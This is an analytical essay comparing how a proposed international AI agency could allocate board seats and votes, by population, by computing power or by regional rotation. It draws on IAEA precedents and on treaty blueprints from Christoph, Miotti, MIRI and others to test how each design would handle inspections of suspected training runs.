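In 2024 the Initiative's work passed to a new group, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the American plan of 1946 for nuclear weapons. Guerreschi (2025) set out the group's aims the following January in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*. He justified more decision-making power for China, the United States and other powerful states as "geopolitical realism", and no longer mentioned literacy or an end date. But he argued that China and the United States should not write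 the treaty alone, because other states would then reject its strict bans and inspections.

More recently, Guerreschi has been campaigning to persuade people around President Trump that he should lead a treaty effort with China. This is very different from a few small states convening an assembly on their own, though it may be a sensible judgment of who could make a treaty happen. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* set a target of three to seven member states by December 2024 and at least 15 by November 2025. Guerreschi now describes the Coalition as ten NGOs and more than forty advisers.

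### A board weighted by population

The argument for weighting votes by population is that the agency's decisions would affect everyone, including the great majority who have no influence over any AI company. One vote per state would give Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, the same say as India, with almost one and a half billion.

No country has close to a majority of the world's population. India and China together have about 35 per cent, so in a plenary of all states they could jointly block any decision that needed two thirds. On a smaller board they would be far stronger. If the ten most populous countries made up the board, with one vote for every ten million people, there would be 469 votes and a decision would need 235. The table gives each member's power by the Banzhaf index, first under this rule and then under the square-root rule explained below.

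| Member | Votes by population | Power | Votes by square root | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 146 | 25% | 38 | 21% |
| China | 142 | 23% | 38 | 21% |
| United States | 35 | 11% | 19 | 11% |
| Indonesia | 29 | 8% | 17 | 9% |
| Pakistan | 26 | 8% | 16 | 9% |
| Nigeria | 24 | 7% | 15 | 7% |
| Brazil | 21 | 6% | 15 | 7% |
| Bangladesh | 18 | 5% | 13 | 6% |
| Russia | 14 | 4% | 12 | 5% |
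| Ethiopia | 14 | 4% | 12 | 5% |

When votes are allocated by population, India and China together have 288 and can pass anything. The other eight members have 181 and can pass nothing without India or China. The index understates the pair's joint power because it assumes that they vote independently. If they always opposed each other, which is perhaps closer to the truth, India would need 89 votes from the other members to win and China would need 93. The other eight would then decide every question, and both sides would most want the support of the United States, which has the most votes among them.

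The square-root rule comes from Lionel Penrose, who also devised the index. One person's vote rarely decides a national election, and is less likely to in a bigger country. If all citizens voted by tossing a coin, the chance of casting the deciding vote would fall with the square root of the number of voters, so it would be half as high in an electorate four times as large. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so an Indian has about half an American's chance of deciding which government casts the country's vote on the board. To give the two citizens equal influence over the board, India's government needs about twice the power of the American one, and four times the power would overcompensate.

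In the table, each country's square-root votes are the square root of its population in millions, rounded. The votes total 195, and a decision needs 98. India has 21 per cent of the power and the United States 11, close to the shares that follow from Penrose's argument. India and China together have only 76 votes and need any two other members to form a majority. The other eight can pass a decision against both if at least seven of them agree. The United States' share of the votes rises from 7 to 10 per cent, but its power barely changes.

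Penrose's reasoning assumes that people vote as if by tossing coins, which they don't, and that elections decide who governs. The second assumption fails for China, whose government would cast votes for 1.4 billion people who cannot vote it out. The directly elected delegates that Guerreschi proposes would help a little with this, provided the Chinese government allowed the election.

Weighting votes by population also has a practical weakness, because the countries with most of the world's people have few of the AI chips, and a majority of votes wouldn't let them enforce a decision inside an American data centre. If the board voted to limit American companies and the United States ignored the decision, the other members could impose sanctions or withhold supplies, but they could do that without a weighted vote.

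### A board weighted by computing power

The newest national figures are in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. The group estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. About 10 per cent has ended up in China, including chips made there.

If each percentage point of computing power were a vote, the United States would have 72 votes and all other countries together would have 28. It could pass any decision alone, whether the rule was a simple majority or two thirds, and the others could pass nothing over its opposition. By the Banzhaf index, it would have all the voting power. This would be true however the other 28 votes were divided, so the poor estimates for smaller countries don't affect the result.

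A threshold of 75 votes would do little to reduce the power of the United States. Suppose the 18 votes held by neither superpower were split evenly among 18 countries. The United States would need three more votes, which it could get from China or from any three of the others, and it would still have 99.5 per cent of the power. Of the 526,736 swings, China would have 172 and each small country 136, so China's ten votes would give it only about a quarter more power than a small country would get from one. China would get a veto only if decisions needed more than 90 per cent of the votes.

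These results don't depend on the exact year. According to an earlier count from Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. For 2031, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes 15 per cent for China, 5 per cent for Europe and 11 per cent for all other countries except the United States. That leaves 69 per cent for the United States, still more than two thirds.

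The argument for allocating votes by computing power is that local courts, customs officers and police have to enforce an agency's limits on training runs where the machines are. The United States and China have about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a rule that every other country accepted without them would cover 18 per cent at most. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases his proposals for international AI institutions on computing power for related reasons. National regulations would apply to developers according to how much computing power they used, an international agency would harmonise and monitor those regulations, and a separate agreement would control the spread of advanced chips.

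The countries with the most chips should not necessarily have the most votes. If votes were allotted by computing power and decided by simple majority, the United States could never lose a vote on whether to inspect an American laboratory. Other governments could not force an inspection, even though their citizens face the same risks. The United States might readily join such an agency, but other countries would have little reason to accept limits that one member could set for them and ignore at home.

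### Whose chips are they?

Votes by computing power would also need a rule for chips located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because many are available through the cloud. The Chinese company ByteDance, for example, has been using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. The votes for those chips would go to Malaysia if location counted, to China if use counted, and to the country where the cloud company has its headquarters if ownership counted.

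The choice would hardly threaten the American majority. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and that figure excludes all other American owners. It matters much more for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese users have computing power equal to 4.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About a million of that comes from foreign clouds, so counting by use would raise China's total by more than a quarter.

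Estimates of China's computing power are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, but claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for China's AI clusters as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the computing power in China.

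Giving votes by computing power might help an agency learn where the chips are, which it needs to know if it wants to limit AI. China, for example, could not claim votes for smuggled chips without admitting that it had them. But governments would also be tempted to exaggerate, for instance by declaring broken or obsolete chips, so inspectors would have to check the declarations before anyone could vote.

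Another problem is that the United States could influence how many votes other countries had, because it already decides who may buy many of the best chips. Under rules it announced in November 2026, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that are not headquartered in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Data centres in third countries also need an American licence before they supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. If votes depended on computing power, Washington could add to a friendly government's votes by approving a data centre on its territory, or keep an unfriendly government's votes down by refusing one.

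A campus planned for Abu Dhabi shows how large the effect could be. The Emirati company G42 is to build it and operate it with several American companies. Its second phase, planned for 2030, would have computing power equal to 20 million H100s, according to a very rough estimate in Epoch AI's list of clusters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the whole world's total at 17.1 million. Other countries will have built a great deal more by 2030, but the United Arab Emirates, with about 11 million people, could still have one of the largest votes in the agency. If the treaty credited the chips to the companies that owned them, however, the country could get almost no votes from the campus.

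### Votes as a reason to build

The world's AI computing power has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If votes were allotted by computing power and growth continued at that rate, a country with 10 per cent of the votes would have about 3 per cent a year after it stopped building, and less than 1 per cent after two. To keep its share, it would have to more than triple its computing power every year. The rule would therefore encourage countries to build quickly, though the agency's purpose may be to slow AI down.

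Weighting votes by computing power would also distort decisions about limits. A cap on new chips would tend to fix each country's share of the votes, so a country that was catching up would have an extra reason to oppose it and the leader an extra reason to support it. The agency could hold the weights fixed for several years to slow the race for computing power, but they would soon be badly out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips is doubling every nine months.

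It is harder to judge how much the votes would add to existing incentives. Epoch AI puts annual spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion, and companies spend that money because they expect profits. A few more votes for the United States, which would have a majority anyway, would not change their plans. The effect would probably be greater in middle-sized countries, especially if a board seat required a certain share of computing power and one more data centre would be enough to reach it.

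Population is much harder to inflate than computing power, since no government can triple its population in a year. That might change if AI systems ever counted as citizens. A country could then add citizens about as fast as it could build data centres, so it could inflate its vote under either system.

### The ten states "most advanced" in AI

An AI agency could avoid weighted votes and copy the IAEA's designated seats for the ten most advanced members. Who got those seats would depend largely on how it defined "advanced". The lists below name ten places under each of three plausible definitions, in alphabetical order.

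| Test | Ten "most advanced" |
| --- | --- |
| Computing power, existing and planned | China, Finland, France, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Frontier models | Canada, China, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Chip manufacture | China, Germany, Israel, Japan, Malaysia, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, United States |

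Only China, Germany, South Korea and the United States are on all three lists. There are 17 names altogether for ten seats.

The list for computing power comes from *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, which Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi* describes in more detail. The ranking gives the ten countries a total of 79 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Stanford HAI's total for the whole world, so it must include data centres that don't exist yet. Their inclusion probably explains why Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates look so strong. It also makes China look weak, though Epoch AI ranks China second for computing power in operation. Both rankings use Epoch AI's data on clusters. A board that applied this test would have to decide whether announced data centres could count towards a seat.

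Poleg, whose chart also uses Epoch AI's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models. If the list were based on those models, the other eight places would be guesswork. They would go to countries with one or two good laboratories, and ownership would make it harder to decide which country to credit. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. If the board credited its models to the United States, Britain would have a much weaker claim to a place.

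A list of ten hides the enormous gap between second and third place, and the countries around tenth place are so close together that any small change in the test would reorder them. The six measures that the IAEA compared in 1988 at least applied to an industry that many countries had. In AI, a strict reading of "most advanced" might give designated seats to only two members, and a generous one would give eight seats to countries that are not very advanced.

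The IAEA's rule about areas would help poorer regions more than any of the tests. No country from Africa, Latin America, Eastern Europe or South East Asia and the Pacific is on the list for computing power. Under the rule, the outgoing board would have to designate one country from each of these four areas, bringing the number of designated seats to 14.

### Taiwan

Taiwan leads in chip manufacture because of TSMC, and this is the only test in which neither the United States nor China comes first. But designated seats go to members, and Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would almost certainly object to it having its own seat.

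Beijing might even argue that factories in Taiwan count as Chinese, which would put China at the top of the list. The United States would not accept that. The treaty could exclude Taiwan's output, but then the test would miss most of what it was meant to measure. It could also divide the credit among the countries that TSMC depends on, such as the Netherlands for its machines and the United States for many of the chip designs. Admitting Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei", the name in MacAskill's plan, would be simpler, but China would have to agree to give it a seat on a body that deals with security.

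Taiwan's absence would also be a problem if votes were based on computing power. The most reliable way to find out how many chips each country has is to count them as they leave the factory. To calculate members' votes, the agency would therefore need records from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, even though Taiwan would have no votes.

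## Blueprints with equal votes, regional seats or no seat rule

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (2024) proposes an agency that would count technology and population together. Joel Christoph of the European University Institute wrote the report for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. IAIGO would enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI development and coordinate an international research programme. Developers would have to report any training run above 1,000 petaflop-days (about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP). The board would combine leading AI states, company leaders and states that take turns by region.

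### Votes in three tiers

IAIGO's plenary would include companies and civil society groups as well as all the member states. It would elect the board, approve the budget and ratify major policies, with these votes:

| Voters | Base votes | Extra votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1: states with advanced AI | 100 each | By technological contribution |
| Tier 2 states | 50 each | By population |
| Tier 3 states | 25 each | None |
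| Companies and civil society groups | 200 between them | None |

Christoph does not define where one tier ends and the next begins, or how many extra votes there would be. The extra votes could easily outweigh the base votes. Suppose the agency had 190 member states, with ten in Tier 1, 60 in Tier 2 and 120 in Tier 3. The base votes would come to 7,200, and the United States would have 100 of them. Suppose also that it received 72 per cent of the extra votes for technology, which is its share of the world's AI computing power. Leaving aside the extra votes for population, this would be the result:

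| Extra votes for technology | US votes | US share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 1,540 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 3,700 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 7,300 | 42% |

Critical decisions need two thirds of all the votes, so the United States could block them alone once there were about 6,000 extra votes.

The extra votes for population would have odd effects at the boundaries between tiers. If Tier 2 states got one extra vote for every million people, India would have about 1,510 votes in that tier. If it were promoted to Tier 1, it would lose its 1,460 population votes and need about 1,410 votes for technology to keep the same total. Ethiopia, with about 140 million people, would have 25 votes in Tier 3, the same as Tuvalu.

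To prevent domination, Christoph adds that "no member or coalition can exercise more than 40% of total voting power". Taken literally, this would stop the plenary from deciding anything, because even a procedural decision needs more than half the votes, and any group of states that provides them is a coalition. He probably means standing alliances, but then someone would have to decide which states are allied. Even under the cap, a state with 40 per cent of the votes could veto every critical decision, since blocking one takes only slightly more than a third.

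### The seats on IAIGO's board

The board, called the Executive Council, would include "representatives from leading AI nations, private sector leaders, and rotating members from other regions". The plan does not set the number of seats for each group or the criteria for a leading AI nation. On a council of 15, the rotating members could hold three seats or ten. "Other regions" could also mean only the regions that have no leading AI nation. Pakistan and Vietnam might then be ineligible for rotating seats if China, which is also in Asia, counts as a leading AI nation.

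Members serve three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row. It is unclear whether the limit applies to states or to their representatives. If it applies to states, the United States and China would have to leave the Council after six years. If it applies to representatives, each government could send someone new and keep its seat for as long as it counted as a leading AI nation.

Christoph seems to want the leading states to stay, and would offer them prominent roles as a reason to join. They might chair the subcommittees on security and monitoring, and the United States and China might jointly lead verification, which would put those two countries in charge of the checks on their own laboratories. But the plan also rotates leadership positions between regions and between types of member, so the leading states would eventually lose these posts.

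The company leaders would be voting on rules for their own industry. Since the largest AI companies are mostly American, their seats might also give the United States a few extra votes in its favour, although companies and their governments often disagree. Christoph recognises that powerful companies could secretly influence the agency. He proposes conflict-of-interest rules, regular rotation of oversight staff and an independent watchdog. It would be simpler to let companies speak at the Council without a vote.

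The Council is meant to decide by qualified majority, a threshold above half, and no member has a veto. Christoph wants to avoid the paralysis of the League of Nations, which needed unanimity for major actions, and the deadlock that vetoes cause at the UN Security Council. But he doesn't say how large the majority must be, and his emergency rules mention "the usual consensus requirement", under which any member could block a decision.

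In an emergency, the Council could shut down a dangerous AI system or restrict computing power worldwide. One passage allows the chair and two deputies to order this themselves, with a review by the full Council within 48 hours. Another requires the agreement of two thirds of the available members, with a review within seven days. Under the first rule, the chair and deputies would have more power than the rest of the Council for up to two days. If the chair alternates between types of member as well as regions, one of the three could be a company executive ordering a competitor to switch off its system.

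The plan also relies on the Security Council to support enforcement against states that defy the agency. Any of the five permanent members could veto such action against itself or an ally. IAIGO's rule against vetoes would therefore matter mainly for penalties it could impose without the Council, such as restrictions on trade in AI hardware.

### A cap first and an agency later

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty of 14 articles. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling that MIRI chose two years later, and require safeguards for those above 10²¹. The treaty does not set up an agency, but under Article VI each member "undertakes to engage in good-faith negotiations to create an international agency".

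The agency would verify that members kept to the treaty, study highly capable AI systems and adjust both thresholds. It could also lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. But the treaty does not establish a board, allocate seats or set a majority for any of these decisions.

Until the agency existed, members would mostly police themselves. They would declare their large concentrations of AI chips and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, but the treaty has no voting rule for these meetings. They would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes.

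The treaty takes effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could bring it into force, although a pair such as Norway and Costa Rica would achieve little by doing so. If the United States and China ratified first, they could settle the agency's main features before anyone else joined, and might well end up with something like the council of two in MIRI's second draft.

A promise to negotiate in good faith is also weak. Miotti drew on the NPT, whose members promised in 1968 to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but the five nuclear powers it recognises still have their weapons. The IAEA already existed and could carry out the NPT's inspections, whereas the compute-cap treaty has no such agency.

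The treaty's members accept that independent evaluators should be able to investigate within their borders, but they still have to negotiate the rules. A leading state that disliked inspections might welcome a delay in those talks. It could sign the treaty, object to every proposed board and receive no inspectors in the meantime. Its partners could leave the treaty at six months' notice if they cited extraordinary events, but leaving would weaken the limits they wanted to enforce.

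The table shows how much each text leaves to later negotiation.

| | Christoph | Miotti |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board members | Leading AI states, company leaders and rotating regional members, in unspecified numbers | Not specified |
| Length of term | Three years, at most two terms in a row | Not specified |
| Majority on the board | "Qualified", with no figure | Not specified |
| Votes in the plenary | Three tiers, with no formula for the extra votes | Not specified |
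| Start of the treaty | Ratification by the major AI powers, with wide support from others | Ratification by any two states |

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, also proceeds in stages. Countries would first adopt laws and policies meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures, and a later phase would develop the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control. The plan aims for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed". Even so, countries that legislated first would probably have an advantage over latecomers, as they would in MIRI's staged path to a council of two.

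In an online discussion of the plan, one reader suggested that GUARD, its proposed joint developer, could sell stock and access to its models, which might make the industry more willing to accept the plan. If the stock carried votes, GUARD would have the same conflict of interest as the project Forethought proposed.

### Leaving the seats to diplomats

Miotti offers his draft as a template for governments and does not explain why it has no seat rule. He may have thought seats were a matter for diplomacy. A researcher has no authority to negotiate for a government, and a list of board members could put off any country missing from it. A short treaty is also quicker to agree on, which matters to someone who thinks dangerous AI may be close.

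Another possible reason is that the right board depends on what the agency does. *International AI Institutions* sorts the proposals for new bodies into seven models, each with a distinct function. According to Nabil, Ho and colleagues suggest a Commission on Frontier AI, a Frontier AI Collaborative and an AI Safety Project, as well as a body like the IAEA. A body that only publishes reports can manage with a loose rule about seats because a country can ignore a report it disagrees with, but a country that loses a vote on inspections may have to open its laboratories.

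The stakes would be even higher under two other 2023 proposals that Miotti cites. Trager and colleagues proposed an agency that would certify whole jurisdictions, so an unfair decision could hurt every AI company in a country. Miotti and two colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which could oversee a moratorium on training above a set amount of computing power.

If a blueprint leaves the seats open, negotiators will have to fill them, and the states whose participation the agency needs most will have the most influence. Nearly all the states that revised the IAEA's draft statute in 1956 got designated seats on its first Board, which is a discouraging precedent. Christoph's plan would recruit the major AI powers and industry leaders as founding members while the treaty was still being written. They would help write the test for a leading AI nation, and would probably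 write it so that they qualified.

The government that convenes the talks also has an advantage, because it can usually write the first draft. China sought this role in July 2025, when it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as the headquarters.

Other countries might still prefer an open negotiation to a finished blueprint. Most of the blueprints come from researchers in the United States and Europe, who have no mandate to decide how many seats Africa should get. But a blueprint can leave the final numbers to governments and still include some limits, such as barring any state from writing the criteria for its own seat.

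### Institutes and consultations

A treaty could also give the main decisions to government experts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that developers above a computing threshold undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies several governments have set up to test AI, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

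A country would then need an institute to have much influence. The network governments founded in 2024 had ten members, including Kenya but not China. Technical staff may judge a model more impartially than diplomats, but most of them work for governments. If an American company's model looked dangerous, the American institute would be under pressure to protect it, and the institute's director might be fired for voting to pause the model.

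*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), from the United Nations University, recommends that a UN advisory body convene inclusive consultations on how much risk from AI the world should accept, submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny and call for a halt to dangerous research. Every country could take part in a consultation without anyone having to allocate votes, but companies and governments could ignore the conclusions.

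When the UN set up a scientific panel on AI, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (Euronews, 2026). Yet the panel has no powers; its experts write assessments and cannot inspect anything. An American government with this view would hardly join IAIGO, which is meant to operate under the UN and could restrict computing power worldwide.

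### Taking turns by region

Rotating seats appeal to countries that are unlikely to lead in AI, because every state in a region can expect a turn and no government can plan on controlling the board indefinitely. Rotation may also make the board's findings easier to accept, since a government accused of hiding a data centre would find it harder to dismiss a board on which its neighbours sat. Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly argues that involving member states in scientific reports on AI can give the reports' conclusions political legitimacy.

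Rotation also avoids having to decide which states are most advanced. If the restrictions in *A Narrow Path* lasted for 20 years, a board with three-year terms would change its members six or seven times. By the end, a list of leading AI states drawn up at the start would probably be badly out of date, but a regional seat would pass to the next country each term.

Temporary members have some reason to behave well, too. A state that harasses a rival with inspections may find its own laboratories under suspicion a few years later, when the rival is on the board. This only works if both states have a realistic chance of a seat, and on a small board most countries would wait a long time. If the ten elected seats in MIRI's September draft passed to new states every two years, the other 188 members of the United Nations would need about 38 years to each have a turn.

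The wait for a seat would also vary by region. If each of the UN's five regional groups had two of the ten seats, one state from each group would join the council each year. Each of Africa's 54 states would then sit for two years in every 54, and each of Eastern Europe's 22 states, excluding Russia, for two years in every 22. An Eastern European country would therefore sit about two and a half times as often as an African one.

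A larger board would shorten the wait for a seat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council of 40 member states as part of the structure around the UN's scientific panel. If all 40 seats rotated every two years, every UN member could serve within about ten years. But a board that size would find it harder than a smaller one to keep an inspector's report confidential.

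The usual objection to short terms is that members leave just as they have learned the job. A delegate without technical support may have to rely on analysis from the secretariat or from a friendly leading state, which would then have influence beyond its own vote. This problem is real but easy to exaggerate, because a country doesn't need to lead in AI to have people who understand it. According to Euronews, the UN's scientific panel has 12 European members from 11 countries, including Latvia and Finland. These experts serve three-year terms, as do members of IAIGO's Council. But a delegate has to follow instructions from a government that may care much less about AI than about trade with the United States or China.

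Wide participation also takes time. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that a UN report involving many member states could follow a cycle of several years, while a separate body should assess the risks of advanced AI annually. An agency could divide its work similarly, with rotating members setting general policy and a smaller group approving urgent inspections. But the leading states would want to join the smaller group, so its membership would be disputed too.

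Rotation can also encourage bloc voting. A country that depends on its neighbours for its next turn on the board has a reason to vote with them even when it disagrees. Suppose a board has three members from each of five regions, and each region votes as a bloc after a majority decision among its own members. Six states, two in each of three regions, could then control nine of the 15 votes, one more than a majority requires, even if the other nine states disagreed.

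## Whether reserved seats shield the states that hold them

The United States and China have about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so they are the countries best able to train a model that an AI agency has banned. Either could do so by hiding the training run, by refusing to stop it or, with enough influence on the board, by persuading other members that there was nothing to inspect. The objection to reserved seats, whether permanent or designated, is that they give these countries a lasting vote on whether to investigate them. An elected member may also vote in its own case, but the plenary can decline to re-elect it.

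The best argument for reserving seats, even if they might help members escape some inspections, is that the United States and China are unlikely to admit inspectors sent by a board on which they have no voice. The treaty would not bind either country if it stayed out, so it would escape inspection entirely, and without both countries the agency could limit very little.

Both arguments assume that a reserved seat gives a state a lot of power. In some blueprints it gives the state one vote among many, and in others a veto.

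### One suspected training run under every design

Suppose electricity records and satellite photographs suggest an American laboratory is training a model far above the legal limit. The United States says the data centre is only serving customers. The agency's staff want to inspect it, and the board has to approve the visit.

The table shows how many votes besides its own the United States would need to stop the inspection, and how many China would need if it were the suspect. It assumes that both countries are on the board and that every member who may vote does so. Christoph does not give a size or a threshold for his council, so that row assumes 15 members and a two-thirds majority. The row for MacAskill's plan treats the inspection as an ordinary decision, and the row for population uses a board of the ten most populous countries.

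| Design | Extra votes the United States needs | Extra votes China needs | May the suspect vote? | Who could inspect a weaker state without cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A board with the IAEA's rules | 17 of 34 | 17 of 34 | Yes | Any 18 of 35 members |
| MIRI's September 2025 draft | 7 of 14 | 7 of 14 | Yes | Any 8 of 15 members |
| MIRI's November 2025 draft | None | None | Yes | The United States and China together |
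| MacAskill's plan | None | The United States' 52% | Yes | The United States alone |
| Votes by computing power | None | The United States' 72 of 100 | Yes | The United States alone |
| Votes by population | 200 of 434 | 93 of 327 | Yes | India and China together |
| Christoph's plan | 5 of 14 | 5 of 14 | Yes | Any 10 of 15 members |
| Miotti's treaty | None | None | There is no board yet | Nobody yet |
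| The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule | 31 of 39 | 31 of 39 | No | Any one member, unless 31 on the council object |

Under MIRI's September draft, the permanent seat gives the United States little protection, because it supplies only one of the eight votes needed to stop the inspection, as an elected seat would. The seat may be more useful for the warning it gives. If the United States objected, the council would probably have to seek consensus for 24 hours before voting, long enough to halt a training run and delete its records.

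None of the blueprints seems to bar a suspected state from voting on its own inspection. Barring it would change little on a board where each member has one vote. To defeat an inspection of itself, the United States needs seven of the other 14 members of the September council to vote no. If it had to sit out, it would still need seven, because a tie of seven to seven would defeat the inspection. On a board of 35, it would need 17 allies with or without a vote of its own.

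Barring a suspected country from voting matters much more where one country can decide the result. If votes followed computing power and the United States could not vote, the other members would have 28 votes, and China and any five small countries could send inspectors. In the council of two, China alone would decide whether to inspect American laboratories. The United States might not accept this, even though it would gain the same power over Chinese laboratories.

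A larger change would be to adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which inspections go ahead by default. To stop an inspection, the suspect on the September council would then need votes from 12 of the 13 members other than itself and its accuser, which would be nearly impossible to get. But any member that disliked the United States could have an American laboratory inspected almost at will.

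The veto in MIRI's November draft protects the United States less against China than the table suggests. The two countries would still watch each other with their own intelligence services, and if the United States refused an inspection, China would probably treat the refusal as a sign of guilt and prepare to leave the agreement. The veto protects much better against other countries. If Brazil suspected that the United States and China were both secretly training banned models, it could request inspections, but those two countries would decide whether to allow them.

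The last column covers the use of inspections to harass other countries. In plans that let one country block an inspection of itself, that country can usually also send inspectors to others with little or no support from other members. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the United States could use the same votes to refuse inspectors and to order an inspection in New Zealand. If inspections counted as major decisions, it would need five other founders to agree before inspecting New Zealand, but it could still refuse an inspection on its own. Small states are safer under the September draft, because sending inspectors to any country takes eight votes.

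### The Board and Russia

The IAEA is a test case because designated members of its Board may vote on their own conduct. Since 2022, the Board has repeatedly voted on Russia's conduct in Ukraine and on Iran's nuclear programme.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained or did not vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March 2022 | Russia's seizure of Ukrainian nuclear sites | 26 | 2 | 7 |
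| 15 September 2022 | Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant | 26 | 2 | 7 |
| 17 November 2022 | Russia's failure to leave the plant | 24 | 2 | 9 |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran's breach of its safeguards obligations | 19 | 3 | 13 |
| 5 March 2026 | Attacks on Ukraine's power grid | 20 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Access to Iran's nuclear sites and uranium | 21 | 3 | 11 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referral of Iran to the UN Security Council | 23 | 3 | 9 |

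Poland and Canada called the IAEA Board's first meeting on Ukraine two days after the Russian invasion began. The Polish government's *The IAEA Board of Governors in Vienna adopted a resolution* (2022) reports that the Board deplored Russia's seizure of nuclear facilities and that only China joined Russia in voting no. Deccan Herald's *IAEA board deplores Russian invasion of Ukraine, only two votes against* (2022) reports that India, which has long held a designated seat, abstained with Pakistan, South Africa, Senegal and Vietnam. The designated members therefore did not unite to protect Russia, which also holds a designated seat.

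In September 2022 the Board told Russia to leave Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant. The Polish government's *The IAEA Board of Governors calls upon Russia to cease all actions* (2022) lists the same two votes against. Russia's mission replied that the West had forced the text through and that most of humanity had not supported it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA board calls for Russia to hand over control of Zaporizhzhia*. Population gives this last claim some support, since India, which abstained, and China have about 2.9 billion people between them, far more than the combined population of the 26 countries in favour. A Board that weighted votes by population and counted abstentions as refusals would have rejected the resolution.

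Russia stayed at the plant. The Board's third resolution expressed "grave concern" that Russia had ignored its earlier calls, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN nuclear watchdog board again urges Russia to end actions* (2022). Support then declined, and a later resolution on Zaporizhzhia got 20 votes, with 12 abstentions, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia*. Ukraine had a seat on the Board by then, so it and Russia could both vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both the accusing state and the accused state from a decision on a challenge inspection.

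The IAEA Board's vote of March 2026 is the best evidence that a seat without a veto protects its holder only weakly. The Board passed a resolution on Ukraine by 20 votes to 4, with the United States, Russia, China and Niger voting against. It was the Board's seventh resolution on Ukraine since the invasion and the first that the United States opposed, as Kyiv Independent's *US joins Russia, China in opposing IAEA resolution* reports. Internazionale's *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine’s power grid* (2026) quotes the American explanation that the resolution was unnecessary and would not help to bring peace. Three of the five countries with permanent seats in MIRI's September draft were on the losing side. Under the November draft, either the United States or China could have blocked the resolution alone.

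### The American strikes on Iran

Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks on the night of 21 June. Two days later, the US representative told the IAEA Board of Governors that American forces had struck three sites linked to uranium enrichment (*The USA at the Extraordinary Session of the IAEA Board of Governors*, 2025). The statement defended the strikes as support for Israel's right to defend itself.

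The Board met about the attacks but does not seem to have voted on them. Iran requested the emergency session held on 16 June on the Israeli strikes, with support from Russia, China and Venezuela, according to Arab Times' *IAEA holds urgent session over Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities* (2025). Italy's Permanent Representation in Vienna's *IAEA. Extraordinary/emergency meeting of the Board of Governors on Iran* (2025) describes the 23 June session as a briefing by the Director General, Rafael Grossi, at which Italy urged a return to negotiations, and mentions no resolution. The EU (2025) called on "all sides" to step back. A year later, Iran's mission complained that the agency could not even "express a simple concern" over the attacks (Dawn, *Iran vows to protect 'inalienable rights' of pursuing nuclear activities*, 2026).

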